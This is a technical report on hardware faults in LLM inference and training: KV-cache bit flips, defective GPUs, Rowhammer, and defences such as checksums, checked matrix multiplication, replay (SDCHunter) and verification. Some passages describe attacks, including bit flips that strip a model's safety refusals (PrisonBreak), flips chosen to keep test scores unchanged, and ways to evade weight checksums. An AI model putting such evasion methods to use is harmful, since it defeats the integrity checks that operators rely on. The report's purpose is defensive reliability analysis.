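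Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, simulated bit flips in the cached values of a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights. They ran 150 trials for each of the 16 bits in a bfloat16 number, 2,400 in all, and compared the model's answers at temperature 0 before and after each flip.

| Bit flipped | Answers that changed | Trials with gibberish |
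|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 19.8% | 0 of 150 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 42.7% | 0 of 150 |
| Sign | 45.9% | 0 of 150 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 54.2% | 24 of 150 |
| Top exponent bit | 91.9% | 127 of 150 |

At 13 of the 16 positions, the altered answers almost always remained fluent and on topic. In one answer, an example atom changed from "Helium" to "Oxygen". The damage affected only users whose requests shared the damaged block. In 120 further trials, every request with a different beginning got exactly the same answer as before. Over 100 successive requests, the share of changed answers did not decline significantly, and the server never discarded the block.

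Yamamoto and Matsuura argue that this makes the fault hard to notice, because most of a service's users see no change and the rest see plausible text. But a changed answer isn't necessarily worse. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes a number by less than 1%, and ordinary differences in server load also change answers at temperature 0. Yamamoto and Matsuura verified that answers never changed on their machine without a flip, so the flips caused the differences, but they didn't measure whether the new answers were less correct. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy in a separate test with random flips in the KV cache, and it fell by only 0.2 to 0.8 points on science questions. With flips in one particularly sensitive layer of Phi, however, accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 82.5% for flips in the layer before.

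The proposed protection is a checksum, which the server computes when it finishes a shared block and again each time before a new request uses the block. If the two checksums differ, the server discards the block and recomputes it from the weights. In a test, this caught all 120 injected flips and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without a flip. A flip can still affect requests already under way, or occur between the check and the moment the GPU reads the block. The checksum also can't detect keys and values that a defective chip computed wrongly, because both checksums would be computed from the same wrong values.

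The check did not measurably slow the model, but the test ran one request at a time on a small workstation whose processor and GPU share memory. On an ordinary server, each check would copy about 2.25 megabytes from the GPU to the processor, and a busy service would need many checks at once.

Nobody has shown that an attacker could use Rowhammer to flip bits in a chosen shared block. According to Yamamoto and Matsuura, *CacheTrap* (2025) flipped bits in the temporary cache of a single request, not in a shared block. SECDED error correction would also correct the single flips Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated, if the operator has switched it on. In April 2026 they offered their check to vLLM's maintainers, who declined it because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments.

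### Chips in particle beams

Fault injection assumes an error has already happened, so engineers put chips in particle beams to learn which parts radiation disturbs most easily. NVIDIA's researchers did this with HBM2 memory. Google tested one of its TPUs with protons for a project to run AI computers in orbit, where there is much more radiation than on the ground, and reported in November 2025 that the HBM was the most sensitive part.

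A particle beam test can help an engineer decide whether a chip would survive in orbit, but it is of little use for understanding corrupted answers from a data centre. Meta estimates that defective chips cause far more silent corruption on the ground than particles do. Testing a few chips in a beam cannot represent those defects.

### Three software bugs that looked like bad luck

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes software faults that made its model Claude give worse answers for several weeks in August and September 2025. Hardware faults can cause similar symptoms, but no operator has published a comparable account of one in a commercial chatbot.

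Starting on 5 August, the first bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from the normal variation in feedback. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed requests sent many more of them to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The company corrected the routing on 4 September and finished installing the fix on all platforms two weeks later.

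The second bug, which began on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely on Google's TPUs, so a few users who asked a question in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic reversed the change that caused it on 2 September. The third bug was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, and could make the model drop the most likely next token. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

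This resembles what happened at ByteDance, although the cause there was defective GPUs. Anthropic gives several reasons why it took so long to find the bugs. Its tests missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three bugs also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

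A defective GPU could go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose one GPU in a thousand is defective, as Meta's estimate implies, and each copy of a model runs on eight GPUs. Then about 0.8% of the copies contain a defective GPU, the same as the share of requests that the first bug affected at the start. Suppose also that accuracy on these copies falls from 84.0% to 79.4%, the worst average loss that Huang and colleagues measured for Phi on yes/no questions. Accuracy across the whole service would fall by less than 0.04 percentage points. An operator would need about four million test questions for a drop of that size to be twice the sampling error, but only about 250 if they tested an affected copy alone.

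Testing each server separately is therefore much more sensitive than watching the average, but this calculation assumes that the fault affects every answer. Many of ByteDance's defective GPUs produced errors much less often, and 250 questions would not expose them. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems, which should catch faults that are frequent enough to lower a score.

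No company appears to have published how often hardware faults corrupt the answers of its commercial services, which is the most important missing figure. The fault-injection studies estimate how likely a flip is to change an answer, but not how often flips happen. The closest substitutes are rates from training clusters, such as ByteDance's one confirmed incident per 81,000 GPU-days. These rates may not hold for inference, which runs different calculations, often in different number formats.

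## Tests of protections and their costs

Some protections prevent bit flips, while others only detect a change so that the operator can reload the model or replace a chip. No single method covers every case. Error correction in memory doesn't detect incorrect multiplications, and a checksum of the weights still matches when the GPU miscalculates.

### Memory that resists Rowhammer

GPUThor caused enough flips to get past SECDED, so Lin and colleagues recommend stronger protections in the memory itself. They describe several remedies but did not test them.

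Chipkill, which IBM presented for server memory in 1997, is a stronger error-correcting code than SECDED. It spreads each block of data over several memory chips, so that the hardware can rebuild the block even if one chip fails completely. It can therefore repair several flips in one chip's share of a block, but it may not be able to repair flips in the shares of several chips. Stronger codes also need more check bits and more memory traffic than SECDED.

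Other remedies try to prevent the flips. Per-row activation counting gives every row its own counter, so the decoys that defeat target row refresh no longer help. On the A6000, the most sensitive cells flip after about 12,000 openings of a neighbouring row. If the chip refreshed a row's neighbours whenever the row's counter reached 5,000, an attacker could open the two rows beside a victim at most 10,000 times in total before the victim's next refresh. A bank can open its rows about 500,000 times between two regular refreshes, so even an attack at full speed would trigger only about 100 extra refreshes.

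The counting itself adds more overhead, because the chip has to update a counter every time it opens a row. The limit must also fall as manufacturers pack cells more densely. Lin and colleagues write that nobody has yet explored the overhead of such defences on GPUs.

Refresh management, the command that no processor issued in the *McSee* tests of DDR5, is simpler. The memory controller counts only the total number of times it opens rows in a bank, so the chip must still identify which rows need extra refreshes. According to Lin and colleagues, some GDDR6X graphics memory uses refresh management, which may help explain why the RTX 4090 showed no flips.

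On existing cards with ECC switched on, an administrator can at least watch for a jump in corrected errors or replaced rows. However, the card doesn't replace a row in response to a silent error. The counter of corrected errors also becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, though an administrator who reads it regularly should have noticed the attack by then.

### Why a check at loading is not enough

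When a server loads a model, it can compute a hash of the weights, which is a checksum designed so that nobody can construct a different file with the same value. With attestation, the hardware also signs a statement of which software or data it loaded, so a customer can check this remotely.

Both describe the weights at one moment. If the server hashes the weights at 9:00 and a bit flips at 9:05, the signed statement still contains the hash of the original weights at noon, because the server has not recomputed it.

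The operator can repeat the check while the model runs. An H100 reads its memory at up to 3.35 terabytes per second, so for a model that takes up 70 gigabytes, one pass over the weights takes

70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second ≈ 0.021 seconds.

Repeating this check once a minute would use about 0.035% of the GPU's time, or more if the GPU computes the hash more slowly than it reads the weights. An altered model could still answer users for up to a minute before the next check. Checking every second would reduce that to one second but use 2.1% of the GPU's time.

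Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) note in *RADAR* that an attacker can evade periodic checks by flipping bits while the network runs, as in the DeepHammer attack. Their method avoids this weakness by checking the weights every time the processor fetches them from main memory.

### A checksum for every group of weights

RADAR divides a layer's 8-bit weights into groups and adds up the weights in each group. It derives a two-bit signature from each sum and compares it with one stored safely on the processor chip. The first bit records whether 128 fits into the sum an odd number of times, and the second does the same for 256.

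Suppose the weights in a group add up to 300. Since 128 goes into 300 twice and 256 goes into it once, the signature is "even, odd". If an attacker flips the top bit of a weight of 5, the weight becomes −123 and the sum falls to 172. Then 128 goes into the sum once and 256 zero times, so the signature changes to "odd, even" and the check detects the attack. But if the attacker also flips the top bit of a weight of −3, that weight becomes 125, the sum returns to 300, and the check misses both flips.

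To make such cancellation hard, RADAR uses a secret key to decide which weights it subtracts instead of adding. It also builds each group from weights that lie far apart in the layer. An attacker who doesn't know the key or the spacing can't tell which flips would cancel.

In a test on ResNet-18, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of ten simulated flips chosen by the gradient search. When it detects a flip, it sets every weight in the group that contains it to zero. Most weights are small, so losing a whole group usually does less harm than keeping one weight that is far too large. The attack reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%. Zeroing the damaged groups raised it to 60.7% with 512 weights per group and to 66.3% with 128. These results don't match the figure of above 69% in the paper's abstract. Reloading the model would restore full accuracy but interrupt the service.

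With 512 weights per group, the signatures for ResNet-18 took up 5.6 kilobytes and the check added 1.8% to the running time. A standard type of checksum, the cyclic redundancy check, added 9.7%. These times come from a simulated eight-core Arm processor that needed over three seconds per image, so they give little indication of how much time the check would add on a GPU.

Storing the signatures would also be a problem for a large language model. With 70 billion weights in groups of 512, the signatures would take 34 megabytes, about two thirds of the H100's L2 cache. Storing them in GPU memory would expose them to the same attack as the weights. Larger groups would take less space, but two flips would be more likely to cancel out, and zeroing a group would do more damage.

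### Attacks designed around a defence

Li and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows how RADAR works but not its secret key. When this attacker made ten additional flips to cancel the first ten, detection fell sharply if each group consisted of neighbouring weights, but stayed about as good as before if each group's weights were spread over the layer.

The attacker can also avoid the top bits. Flipping the second-highest bit changes the sum by only 64, which changes the two-bit signature about half the time. On ResNet-20, about 30 such flips did as much damage as ten flips of top bits. A third signature bit can catch these flips, but it takes more storage and leaves the lower bits poorly protected. RADAR therefore forces an attacker to make more flips, but it doesn't guarantee finding every harmful change.

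A more basic way to evade a weight checksum is to flip bits outside the weights. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) describes such attacks on neural networks that a compiler has turned into stand-alone programs. They need 1.4 flips on average, compared with 12 to 24 in the earlier attacks that the study lists. The earlier figures come from the original papers, so the comparison doesn't hold the networks and goals constant. Regardless of the number of flips, a checksum of the weights can't detect a change elsewhere in the program. An attacker may also be able to alter the code that computes the checksum, because it is in memory too.

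Operators could extend the checksum to the program's instructions, since these don't normally change while it runs. The checksum still wouldn't cover page tables, temporary results and other data that change constantly.

Another defence keeps attackers from predicting which part of the network will produce the answer. *Aegis* (2023) attaches extra classifiers, or exits, to the inner layers of an image classifier and chooses among them at random. Attacks that change only the last layer don't affect answers from earlier exits. The study tested three targeted attacks, with up to 50 flips each, and attacks adapted to the defence. It found that an older design with extra exits but no random choice was less effective against adapted attacks. Attackers can plan for a fixed set of exits, so good results against existing attacks don't show that such a design will work against new ones.

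### Proofs that a network tolerates a flip

Testing a defence against known attacks can't show that it will stop unknown ones. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) try to prove that no flip within a stated limit can change a network's answer. Their program, BFAVerifier, works on networks whose parameters are stored as integers. The parameters are the weights and the biases, constants added to each sum.

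In one BFAVerifier example, a 4-bit weight is stored as −1, with a scale of 1/7. Flipping one of its four bits turns the −1 into 7, −5, −3 or −2. For one input, the network's two outputs are 0 and −0.14, so it chooses the first class. If the −1 becomes 7, the second output rises to 1 and the network chooses the second class. BFAVerifier must check every parameter in the network over a whole range of inputs, and either find such a case or prove that none exists.

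The program first replaces one parameter with a range that contains all the values it could take after a flip, then computes a range for each output. If the correct class always has the highest score, no flip in that parameter can change the answer. The output ranges are wider than necessary, so a failed proof doesn't mean that a harmful flip exists. When the proof fails, the program passes the problem to a solver, which does an exact search but can take very long.

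The researchers tested networks that recognize handwritten digits and networks that generate collision-avoidance advice for unmanned aircraft. Each task combined a network, a range of inputs and a maximum of one, two or four flipped bits, all in the same parameter. Each task had a time limit of one hour.

| Network | Tasks | Proved safe | Harmful flip found | No result in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
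| Collision avoidance, six layers of 50 neurons | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| Digits, 109,700 parameters | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| Digits, 129,900 parameters | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |

The paper lists all 360 tasks on the network with 109,700 parameters as solved, but its own counts add up to 326.

A proof that a neural network satisfies a safety property may not hold after a hardware fault changes the network's parameters. In the collision-avoidance tests, the researchers first verified that the undamaged networks satisfied every safety property they tested. Changing a single parameter was then enough to violate the property in four out of five tasks.

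For larger digit networks, with up to 6.06 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues checked only a random sample of parameters in each layer, which doesn't prove anything about the rest. The largest network they checked completely has 129,900 parameters. A language model with 8 billion weights has about 60,000 times as many. The proofs also cover only one altered parameter at a time. To cover two, the program would have to consider about 8.4 billion pairs in the 129,900-parameter network.

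A more practical use of BFAVerifier is to identify the few parameters that need protection. In most of the tasks, it proved over 99% of the parameters safe, so an operator of a small network could add checksums only for the rest.

### Checked matrix multiplication

Protections for stored weights don't help if the hardware reads the right numbers but multiplies them wrongly. The most direct check is to do every calculation twice, which doubles the amount of computation. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, allows a check that takes much less computation.

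Suppose the GPU multiplies these two matrices:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8].

The correct product is

C = [19 22; 43 50].

The rows of C add up to 41 and 93. The program can get the same totals without using C. It adds up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplies A by those two numbers:

1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41

3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

If the GPU returns 54 instead of 50, the second row of C adds up to 97 instead of 93. This mismatch shows that the second row contains an error.

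The check takes less computation relative to the matrix multiplication as the matrices grow. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion individual multiplications, while the check takes about 17 million, plus some additions. The check can miss errors that cancel each other in the same row.

The weights don't change during inference, so a server could compute their row sums once, when it loads the model. The check would then also detect a weight that flipped later, because the product would use the altered weight and the stored sum would not. If the program recomputes the row sums each time, both totals include the altered weight, so they agree and the check misses the flip.

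Rounding is the main difficulty, because in bfloat16 the two totals usually differ a little even on a healthy GPU, and these differences can hide a real error. For training at ByteDance, Lei and colleagues therefore compute the totals from unrounded numbers, which are available because tensor cores add up products in 32-bit precision before rounding the result to bfloat16. In tests with artificial errors, this version detected nearly all errors as large as the typical rounding difference. With totals from the rounded results, errors had to be about 10,000 times larger to be detected as reliably.

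Lei and colleagues tested their system only in training. Inference uses the same arithmetic, but a server that generates text for a few users multiplies matrices of very different shapes, so an operator would have to measure the overhead separately.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

Another way to check inference is to save some answers and recompute them on other hardware from a separate, intact copy of the weights. This can reveal a changed weight or wrong arithmetic, though the published methods are mainly meant to detect whether a provider has secretly replaced the model with a cheaper one.

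The checker feeds the original answer into the reference model and computes how likely each token was, given the text before it. Generating the answer again and comparing the texts wouldn't be enough, because even healthy servers often produce different texts. If the original server chose a token with a probability of 43% over one with 44%, rounding is a plausible explanation. If the reference model gives the chosen token almost no chance at temperature 0, something other than rounding went wrong. This check takes less time than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens of a known text together.

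Token-DiFR, a method introduced in *DiFR* (2025), extends this to randomly sampled answers by giving the server and the checker the same random numbers. It reliably recognised a model compressed to 4 bits per weight within 300 tokens of output. *TOPLOC* (2025) compares values from inside the network instead of tokens. The server stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the largest values for every 32 tokens, and the checker tests whether its own values are close enough.

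These results don't show that the methods would detect hardware faults. Compressing a model to 4 bits changes nearly all its weights slightly and affects every answer, while a bit flip may change only one weight and a defective chip may make errors only occasionally. A flip that ruins the model would be obvious after a few tokens. But a flip in the lowest mantissa bits may have less effect than the differences between two healthy GPUs, in which case a checker that allows for those differences would miss it.

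How quickly the operator finds a fault also depends on how many answers it recomputes. Suppose each copy of a model answers 1,000 requests a day and the operator recomputes 1% of the answers, or ten a day from each copy. If a flipped weight noticeably changes every answer from one copy, the operator can find it within a day. But if a defective GPU spoils one answer in 10,000, that copy gives a wrong answer every ten days, and the sample would include one about every 1,000 days.

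A backdoor is equally hard to catch by chance, because the altered model and the reference model give different outputs only when the trigger is present. If an attacker uses the trigger once, that request has a 1% chance of being sampled. If it is sampled, the difference should be large, and the checker doesn't need to know the trigger, whereas an ordinary accuracy test would require knowing it.

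### Checks built into training

Training programs often save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and computing them again during the backward pass. On a healthy GPU with fixed settings, the two versions should match bit for bit. Lei and colleagues built a system that computes a short fingerprint of each version and compares the fingerprints. It is also called AEGIS but is unrelated to the 2023 defence. The check adds little overhead because the training program already does the duplicate calculation.

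They combine this with checked matrix multiplication and a check specific to attention. In attention, each token distributes a total weight of 1 among the tokens it draws on, so in the backward pass the gradient for each token is split into shares that add up to the original amount. If the totals before and after don't match, a calculation went wrong.

When a checksum looks suspicious, the system saves the few numbers it needs to repeat that part of the calculation. It repeats the calculation later, while the GPU is waiting for data from other GPUs, and reports an error only if the results differ. The threshold for suspicion rises after an alarm and falls again when there are no more alarms, which limits the number of repeats.

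With all these checks running, training took 2 to 3% longer in tests on up to 1,024 GPUs. In the production runs, the researchers checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications, which reduced the slowdown to 0.86%. They confirmed 18 incidents on 13 GPUs in these runs, finding 12 by comparing recomputed results and the other six through checksums and related warnings. Only three of the 18 had caused a visible training failure.

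Lei and colleagues also tried the system on eight machines that had produced silent errors before. It detected all eight, while the manufacturer's diagnostic tests detected two. No single type of check found them all. The result shows that the new checks find faults that the manufacturer's tests miss, but it isn't a fair estimate of how good those tests are in general, because all eight machines had passed such tests before training.

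One of the eight machines had faulty memory. A number saved during the forward pass had one flipped bit when the GPU read it back in the backward pass, and ECC reported no error. This conflicts with the view of Zheng and colleagues, at the same company, that ECC-protected memory was not a source of silent corruption. The bit may have flipped on the way to memory, before the hardware computed the check bits, or on the way back, after it had checked them. Lei and colleagues suspect that ECC itself failed. One case isn't enough to tell how common this is, but it means that a clean ECC record doesn't prove the stored numbers were right.

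In another case, a GPU with a memory fault passed every test after a restart, but the researchers detected the same fault again a month later. Restarting a machine and testing it once is therefore a poor way to decide whether to keep using it.

The system is known to have missed one fault, which was in a part of the model outside the layers it checks. It may have missed others that are harder to discover. Comparing two runs of a calculation on the same GPU reveals an error only if the GPU doesn't make exactly the same error twice. Lei and colleagues report that every fault they observed was irregular, but the check that found the most faults can't detect perfectly regular ones. In the other ByteDance study, some of the defective GPUs made errors in every repetition. Comparing results from different GPUs avoids the problem of a GPU repeating its own error.

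### Replaying a suspicious training run

Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter, which compares different GPUs. It repeats the training steps around a suspicious event and looks for the first place where the results from two groups of machines differ.

Replay can expose a fault only if healthy machines produce exactly the same bits. ByteDance therefore fixes the random numbers, the GPU programs and the order in which machines add up each other's results. It keeps these settings on during normal training because a replay under different settings might not trigger the fault again. Zheng and colleagues measured a change of less than 0.01% in the time per step with these settings on, and report that reproducible training cut debugging time by 70%. Thinking Machines Lab saw a much larger slowdown when it made inference reproducible, but it had to keep results the same when batch sizes changed, which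 isn't necessary for a replay with identical batches.

In the first of two diagnostic phases, SDCHunter returns to a recent checkpoint and divides the cluster into two halves, which process the same training data. A large model's layers are divided among several groups of GPUs. SDCHunter hashes only the numbers that pass between these groups and compares the hashes from the two halves. If the hashes differ and it isn't clear which half is wrong, it runs a third copy on spare machines.

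This phase repeats fewer than 100 steps and adds about 3% to their running time. In separate measurements with models of 50 and 150 billion weights, the added time ranged from 1.1 to 3.9%. Narrowing the fault to one group of machines can take hours. The operator then removes that group, and training resumes within an hour.

In the second phase, away from the training run, SDCHunter repeats the affected step on the suspicious group and on a healthy one, this time computing hashes throughout every layer. The first mismatch between the groups' hashes identifies the defective GPU and the operation that went wrong. Engineers then repeat that part of the workload many times to confirm the fault, which took less than an hour in ByteDance's cases.

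Splitting the work this way avoids most of the slowdown from detailed checking. Computing a hash after every operation would make training take almost eight times as long. Heavy monitoring also changed how the defective GPUs behaved, as Ma and colleagues had seen on Amazon's machines. On two of ByteDance's GPUs, the error rate fell, and errors appeared that hadn't occurred without it.

SDCHunter had handled 40 incidents by the time of publication. Zheng and colleagues report that it covers 100% of the confirmed defective GPUs, but this figure means little if the list of those GPUs came from SDCHunter itself, as seems likely from the numbers. Their tests with artificial errors are more informative.

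| Method | Errors found | Average steps until detection | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the loss | 16% | 127 | 0% |
| Watching the size of the gradients | 17% | 109 | 0% |
| Limits on the optimizer's running averages | 33% | 25 | 1% |
| SDCHunter | 91% | 3 | 3.9% |
| Comparing all intermediate results | 100% | 0 | over 1,000% |

Like the TU Berlin detector, the third method monitors the optimizer, but it uses different limits. It found only a third of the errors in these tests, while the TU Berlin detector prevented all measurable damage in its own tests. Both results can be right, because an error that hardly changes an update is hard to detect this way and may also do little harm.

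A replay of fewer than 100 steps would be very unlikely to trigger the rarest faults at ByteDance, which appeared once in 100 million repetitions. The paper doesn't explain how the first phase caught the GPUs with these faults.

A larger gap is that SDCHunter starts only after someone or something has noticed a problem, such as a crash or a loss spike. To test how much corruption can go unnoticed in the loss, Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the numbers in a training run by 1% or 10%. The loss at first differed from that of the unaltered run by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. Of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues recorded, 15 caused no visible failure. SDCHunter can find the GPU behind a visible problem, but operators need continuous checks to discover the others. Zheng and colleagues hope to build their hashes into the programs that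 send data between GPUs, which might reduce the overhead enough to make continuous comparison practical.

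## What hardware faults mean for tests made before deployment

Developers test a model before release and rely on the results for as long as the model is in service. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. In the tests, a network with weights W, computed correctly, showed behaviour B.
2. The service runs the same weights W and computes them correctly.
3. Therefore, the service shows behaviour B.

A test made before deployment might show that a model "answers 84% of these questions correctly" or "refuses to help with weapons". Expecting the same behavior after deployment assumes that the hardware runs the model correctly. It also assumes that users' requests resemble the test questions, but that assumption can fail even without hardware faults.

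Step 2 contains two claims, that the service runs W and that it computes W correctly, and either can fail without the other. If a stored weight changes after loading (case a), the service no longer runs W. A chip that miscalculates during inference (case b) leaves W unchanged but makes the service compute it incorrectly. Step 1 can also fail if the developer runs the tests on a GPU that miscalculates.

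An error during training (case c) breaks neither step, as long as the developer tests the finished weights. The error matters if the developer skips a test because an earlier model trained the same way passed it.

A simple bound shows how much step 2 matters:

rate of bad answers in service ≤ rate for W computed correctly + share of answers for which step 2 fails.

Hardware faults weaken claims about very rare failures much more than claims about ordinary accuracy. Suppose a developer sends a model 3,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If the model complied with 0.1% of such requests, the probability of this result would be only 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the developer can be fairly confident that the compliance rate is below 0.1%. If hardware faults affect another 0.01% of answers, the bound for the service rises only to 0.11%. But if the developer had established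 a rate below one in a million, the same faults would make the bound about 100 times as high.

### Scores, red-team results, proofs and hashes

Developers use several kinds of evidence about a model. Benchmark scores measure average performance. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke dangerous answers. For small networks, researchers can prove that a property holds for every input in some range. A hash identifies the weights.

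| Evidence | A stored weight changes in service (a) | A chip miscalculates in service (b) | An error occurs in training (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Describes the old weights | Describes correct arithmetic | Valid for the finished weights |
| Red-team result | The altered model may lack the refusals that testers saw | A fault may affect a refusal on one server and not on another | Valid for the finished weights, but not after further training |
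| Proof | Concerns a different network | Assumes arithmetic that the chip did not perform | Valid if it covers the finished weights |
| Hash | Correct at loading, wrong if the operator computes it again | Stays correct | Matches the weights that the faulty run produced |

Benchmark scores are the most robust of these results because they average over many questions, and a small change to the network usually makes some answers worse and others better. Red-team results depend on behaviour that should almost never occur, so an unchanged average benchmark score is only weak evidence that they still hold. None of the training experiments on faulty hardware measured refusals.

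A proof covers more inputs than any test can, but it applies to only one set of weights, and in the collision-avoidance networks changing a single parameter was often enough to violate the proven property. A hash can confirm that the weights are still the tested ones, and the operator can recompute it at any time, but it gives no information about behaviour. Regular hashes and good tests together support every part of the argument except the claim that the chips calculate correctly.

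### The case for trusting the tests

Much of the evidence supports the most reassuring view of hardware faults, which is that they are rare and nearly all either harmless or obvious to the operator. Nearly all the models fine-tuned on Amazon's defective machines were as accurate as those fine-tuned on healthy machines, and single bit flips in GPU registers caused far more crashes than silent errors.

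The faults also seem rare compared with the number of answers a service gives. ByteDance confirmed one incident of silent corruption per 81,000 GPU-days in training. If inference had the same rate, and each copy of a model ran on eight GPUs and gave 1,000 answers a day, there would be about one incident for every ten million answers. The share of corrupted answers could be higher, because one incident can affect many answers.

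A random accident is far less likely to resemble a careful attack. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights has 1.12 trillion bits. One bit in 16 is a top exponent bit, where a flip usually does obvious damage. If 20 bits flip at random, the chance that at least one is a top exponent bit is 1 − (15/16)²⁰, or about 72%.

Suppose an attacker has found 20 particular bits that together remove a model's refusals without affecting its other abilities. The chance that 20 random flips would hit exactly these bits is

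20! ÷ (1.12 × 10¹²)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 4 × 10²²².

Even if 10¹⁰⁰ other sets of 20 bits had the same effect, the chance that 20 random flips would hit one of them would be only about 1 in 4 × 10¹²². If half of all the bits in the model flipped at random, the chance that all 20 bits in a given set were among them would still be only about one in a million, and some 35 billion weights would also have a flipped top exponent bit.

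The calculation is less conclusive when flipping a single bit is enough to do harm, because a random flip has to hit only one of the bits for which this is true. Nobody knows how many bits can change an important behaviour without anyone noticing, since researchers have tested only small numbers of candidates.

### Defective chips repeat their errors

These calculations assume that bit flips are independent. That is reasonable for flips caused by cosmic rays, but defective chips cause most silent corruption in data centres, and they tend to make errors repeatedly, often only for certain inputs.

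Running every important request twice on one GPU is a weaker check than it seems. If random errors make one answer in 10,000 wrong, both answers will be wrong only once in 100 million requests, but a GPU that repeats its errors can get both wrong in the same way. Rausand explains in *Reliability of Safety Systems* that two layers of protection count as independent only if no common cause can defeat both.

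Errors that depend on the input can also be hard to detect from an average score. Suppose 0.1% of questions trigger a defect that always spoils the answer. More than a third of 1,000-question tests would contain no such question, and the rest would typically show a loss of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. But a customer who mainly asks such questions would get mostly wrong answers.

A defective multiplier can repeat its errors, but those errors depend on the numbers it receives, and nothing in the evidence suggests that they are more likely to remove a model's refusals than to damage its grammar or arithmetic. Because the errors repeat, operators cannot assume that they are spread thinly over all users, but the repetition does not make a defect any more likely to reproduce a 20-bit attack by accident. For accidental faults, tests of average behaviour therefore remain good evidence about the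 service as a whole. Operators need additional checks on individual GPUs to support claims about every copy of the model or about very rare failures.

### An attacker chooses the bits

An attacker can choose which bits to flip instead of relying on chance. There are about 4 × 10²²² ways to choose 20 bits from a model with 70 billion weights. No developer could test them all, but an attacker needs only one that works. The attacker can also choose flips that preserve the scores the developer measured, as the backdoor experiments show for image classifiers. Testing the original weights therefore cannot put an upper limit on how badly the altered model can behave.

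*PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that this problem affects the safety training of language models. Flipping only 5 to 25 bits in each of ten openly available models made them comply with harmful requests in 80 to 98% of cases, with little effect on their usefulness. Models with weaker safety training needed fewer flips, so developers can make the attack somewhat harder by strengthening that training, but their tests cannot rule it out.

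An attacker may not need to analyse the exact model under attack. Many image-reading models are built on a public language model. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) selected bits in public language models and flipped the bits at the same positions in image-reading models built on them. The effects varied with how they selected the bits. A single flip could make a model tend to give the same string of text for different inputs, which an operator would probably notice.

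The argument about attackers is correct about tests, but it does not show how likely an attack is. In the bound above, the second term becomes the probability that someone succeeds in altering the weights. Test scores cannot reduce this probability, but the operator can, by keeping other people's programs off the GPUs, switching on ECC and checking the weights often.

### Could one flip reverse a model's aims?

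A more dramatic worry is that a single bit flip could make a model work against its developers' aims. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a software bug at OpenAI that did something similar during training.

OpenAI was training a language model to continue texts in a way that people would rate highly. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict people's ratings, and training adjusted the language model to raise the predicted rating, r. To keep the text natural, the program subtracted a penalty K that grew as the model's choice of words moved away from that of the original model. Training therefore tried to maximise

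r − βK,

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

A code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, presumably because reversing the whole expression gives −r + βK, which rewards the model for abandoning natural language. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, which in effect gave −r − βK, so the model learned to write natural text that people would rate as low as possible.

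The rating instructions told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote only such text, even when the text it had to continue was innocent. The researchers were asleep while this happened and noticed it only after training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to stop the training, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop the assembly line.

The wrong sign in OpenAI's code affected every update of the weights. Training runs in this project could include two million trials, so training could adjust the whole network towards the wrong goal many times. A bit flip in a finished model changes one number out of billions, and no later training adjusts the other weights to fit it. The flip could reverse the model's aims only if it hit a number that controls those aims by itself. Sign flips in particular do little, as the earlier film-review test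 with 500 of them showed.

Yan and colleagues come closest to claiming such a reversal. They report that after a single bit flip, a model answered ordinary questions with statements such as "humans should be exterminated". They also report that flipping bits in a running computer's memory reduced the model's accuracy from 73.5% to 0%. A model that gets everything wrong may produce a hostile sentence without having a hostile aim.

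The hardware claim is also doubtful. Yan and colleagues give the attack's rate as about 464 memory accesses per second. That is only about 30 accesses in the 64 milliseconds between refreshes, but published Rowhammer thresholds are in the thousands. Unless the figure is for something else, Rowhammer cannot explain the flips.

A hardware fault during training could in principle resemble the OpenAI bug more closely, but averaging gradients across GPUs offers some protection. If one GPU in 1,000 reversed the sign of its gradients and the others worked correctly, the average would still point in the right direction at 99.8% of its normal strength. A fault in a single number that all the GPUs share, such as β, would be more dangerous. If β had the wrong sign, training would reward the model for moving away from natural language and would probably produce gibberish. Either fault would occur before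 the developer tests the finished model.

### Failure budgets

Engineers who design brakes or industrial controls assume that some hardware will fail. If AI operators took the same approach, they would set a limit on dangerous failures and use redundancy and checks during operation to stay below it, so they would not need pre-deployment tests to stay valid forever.

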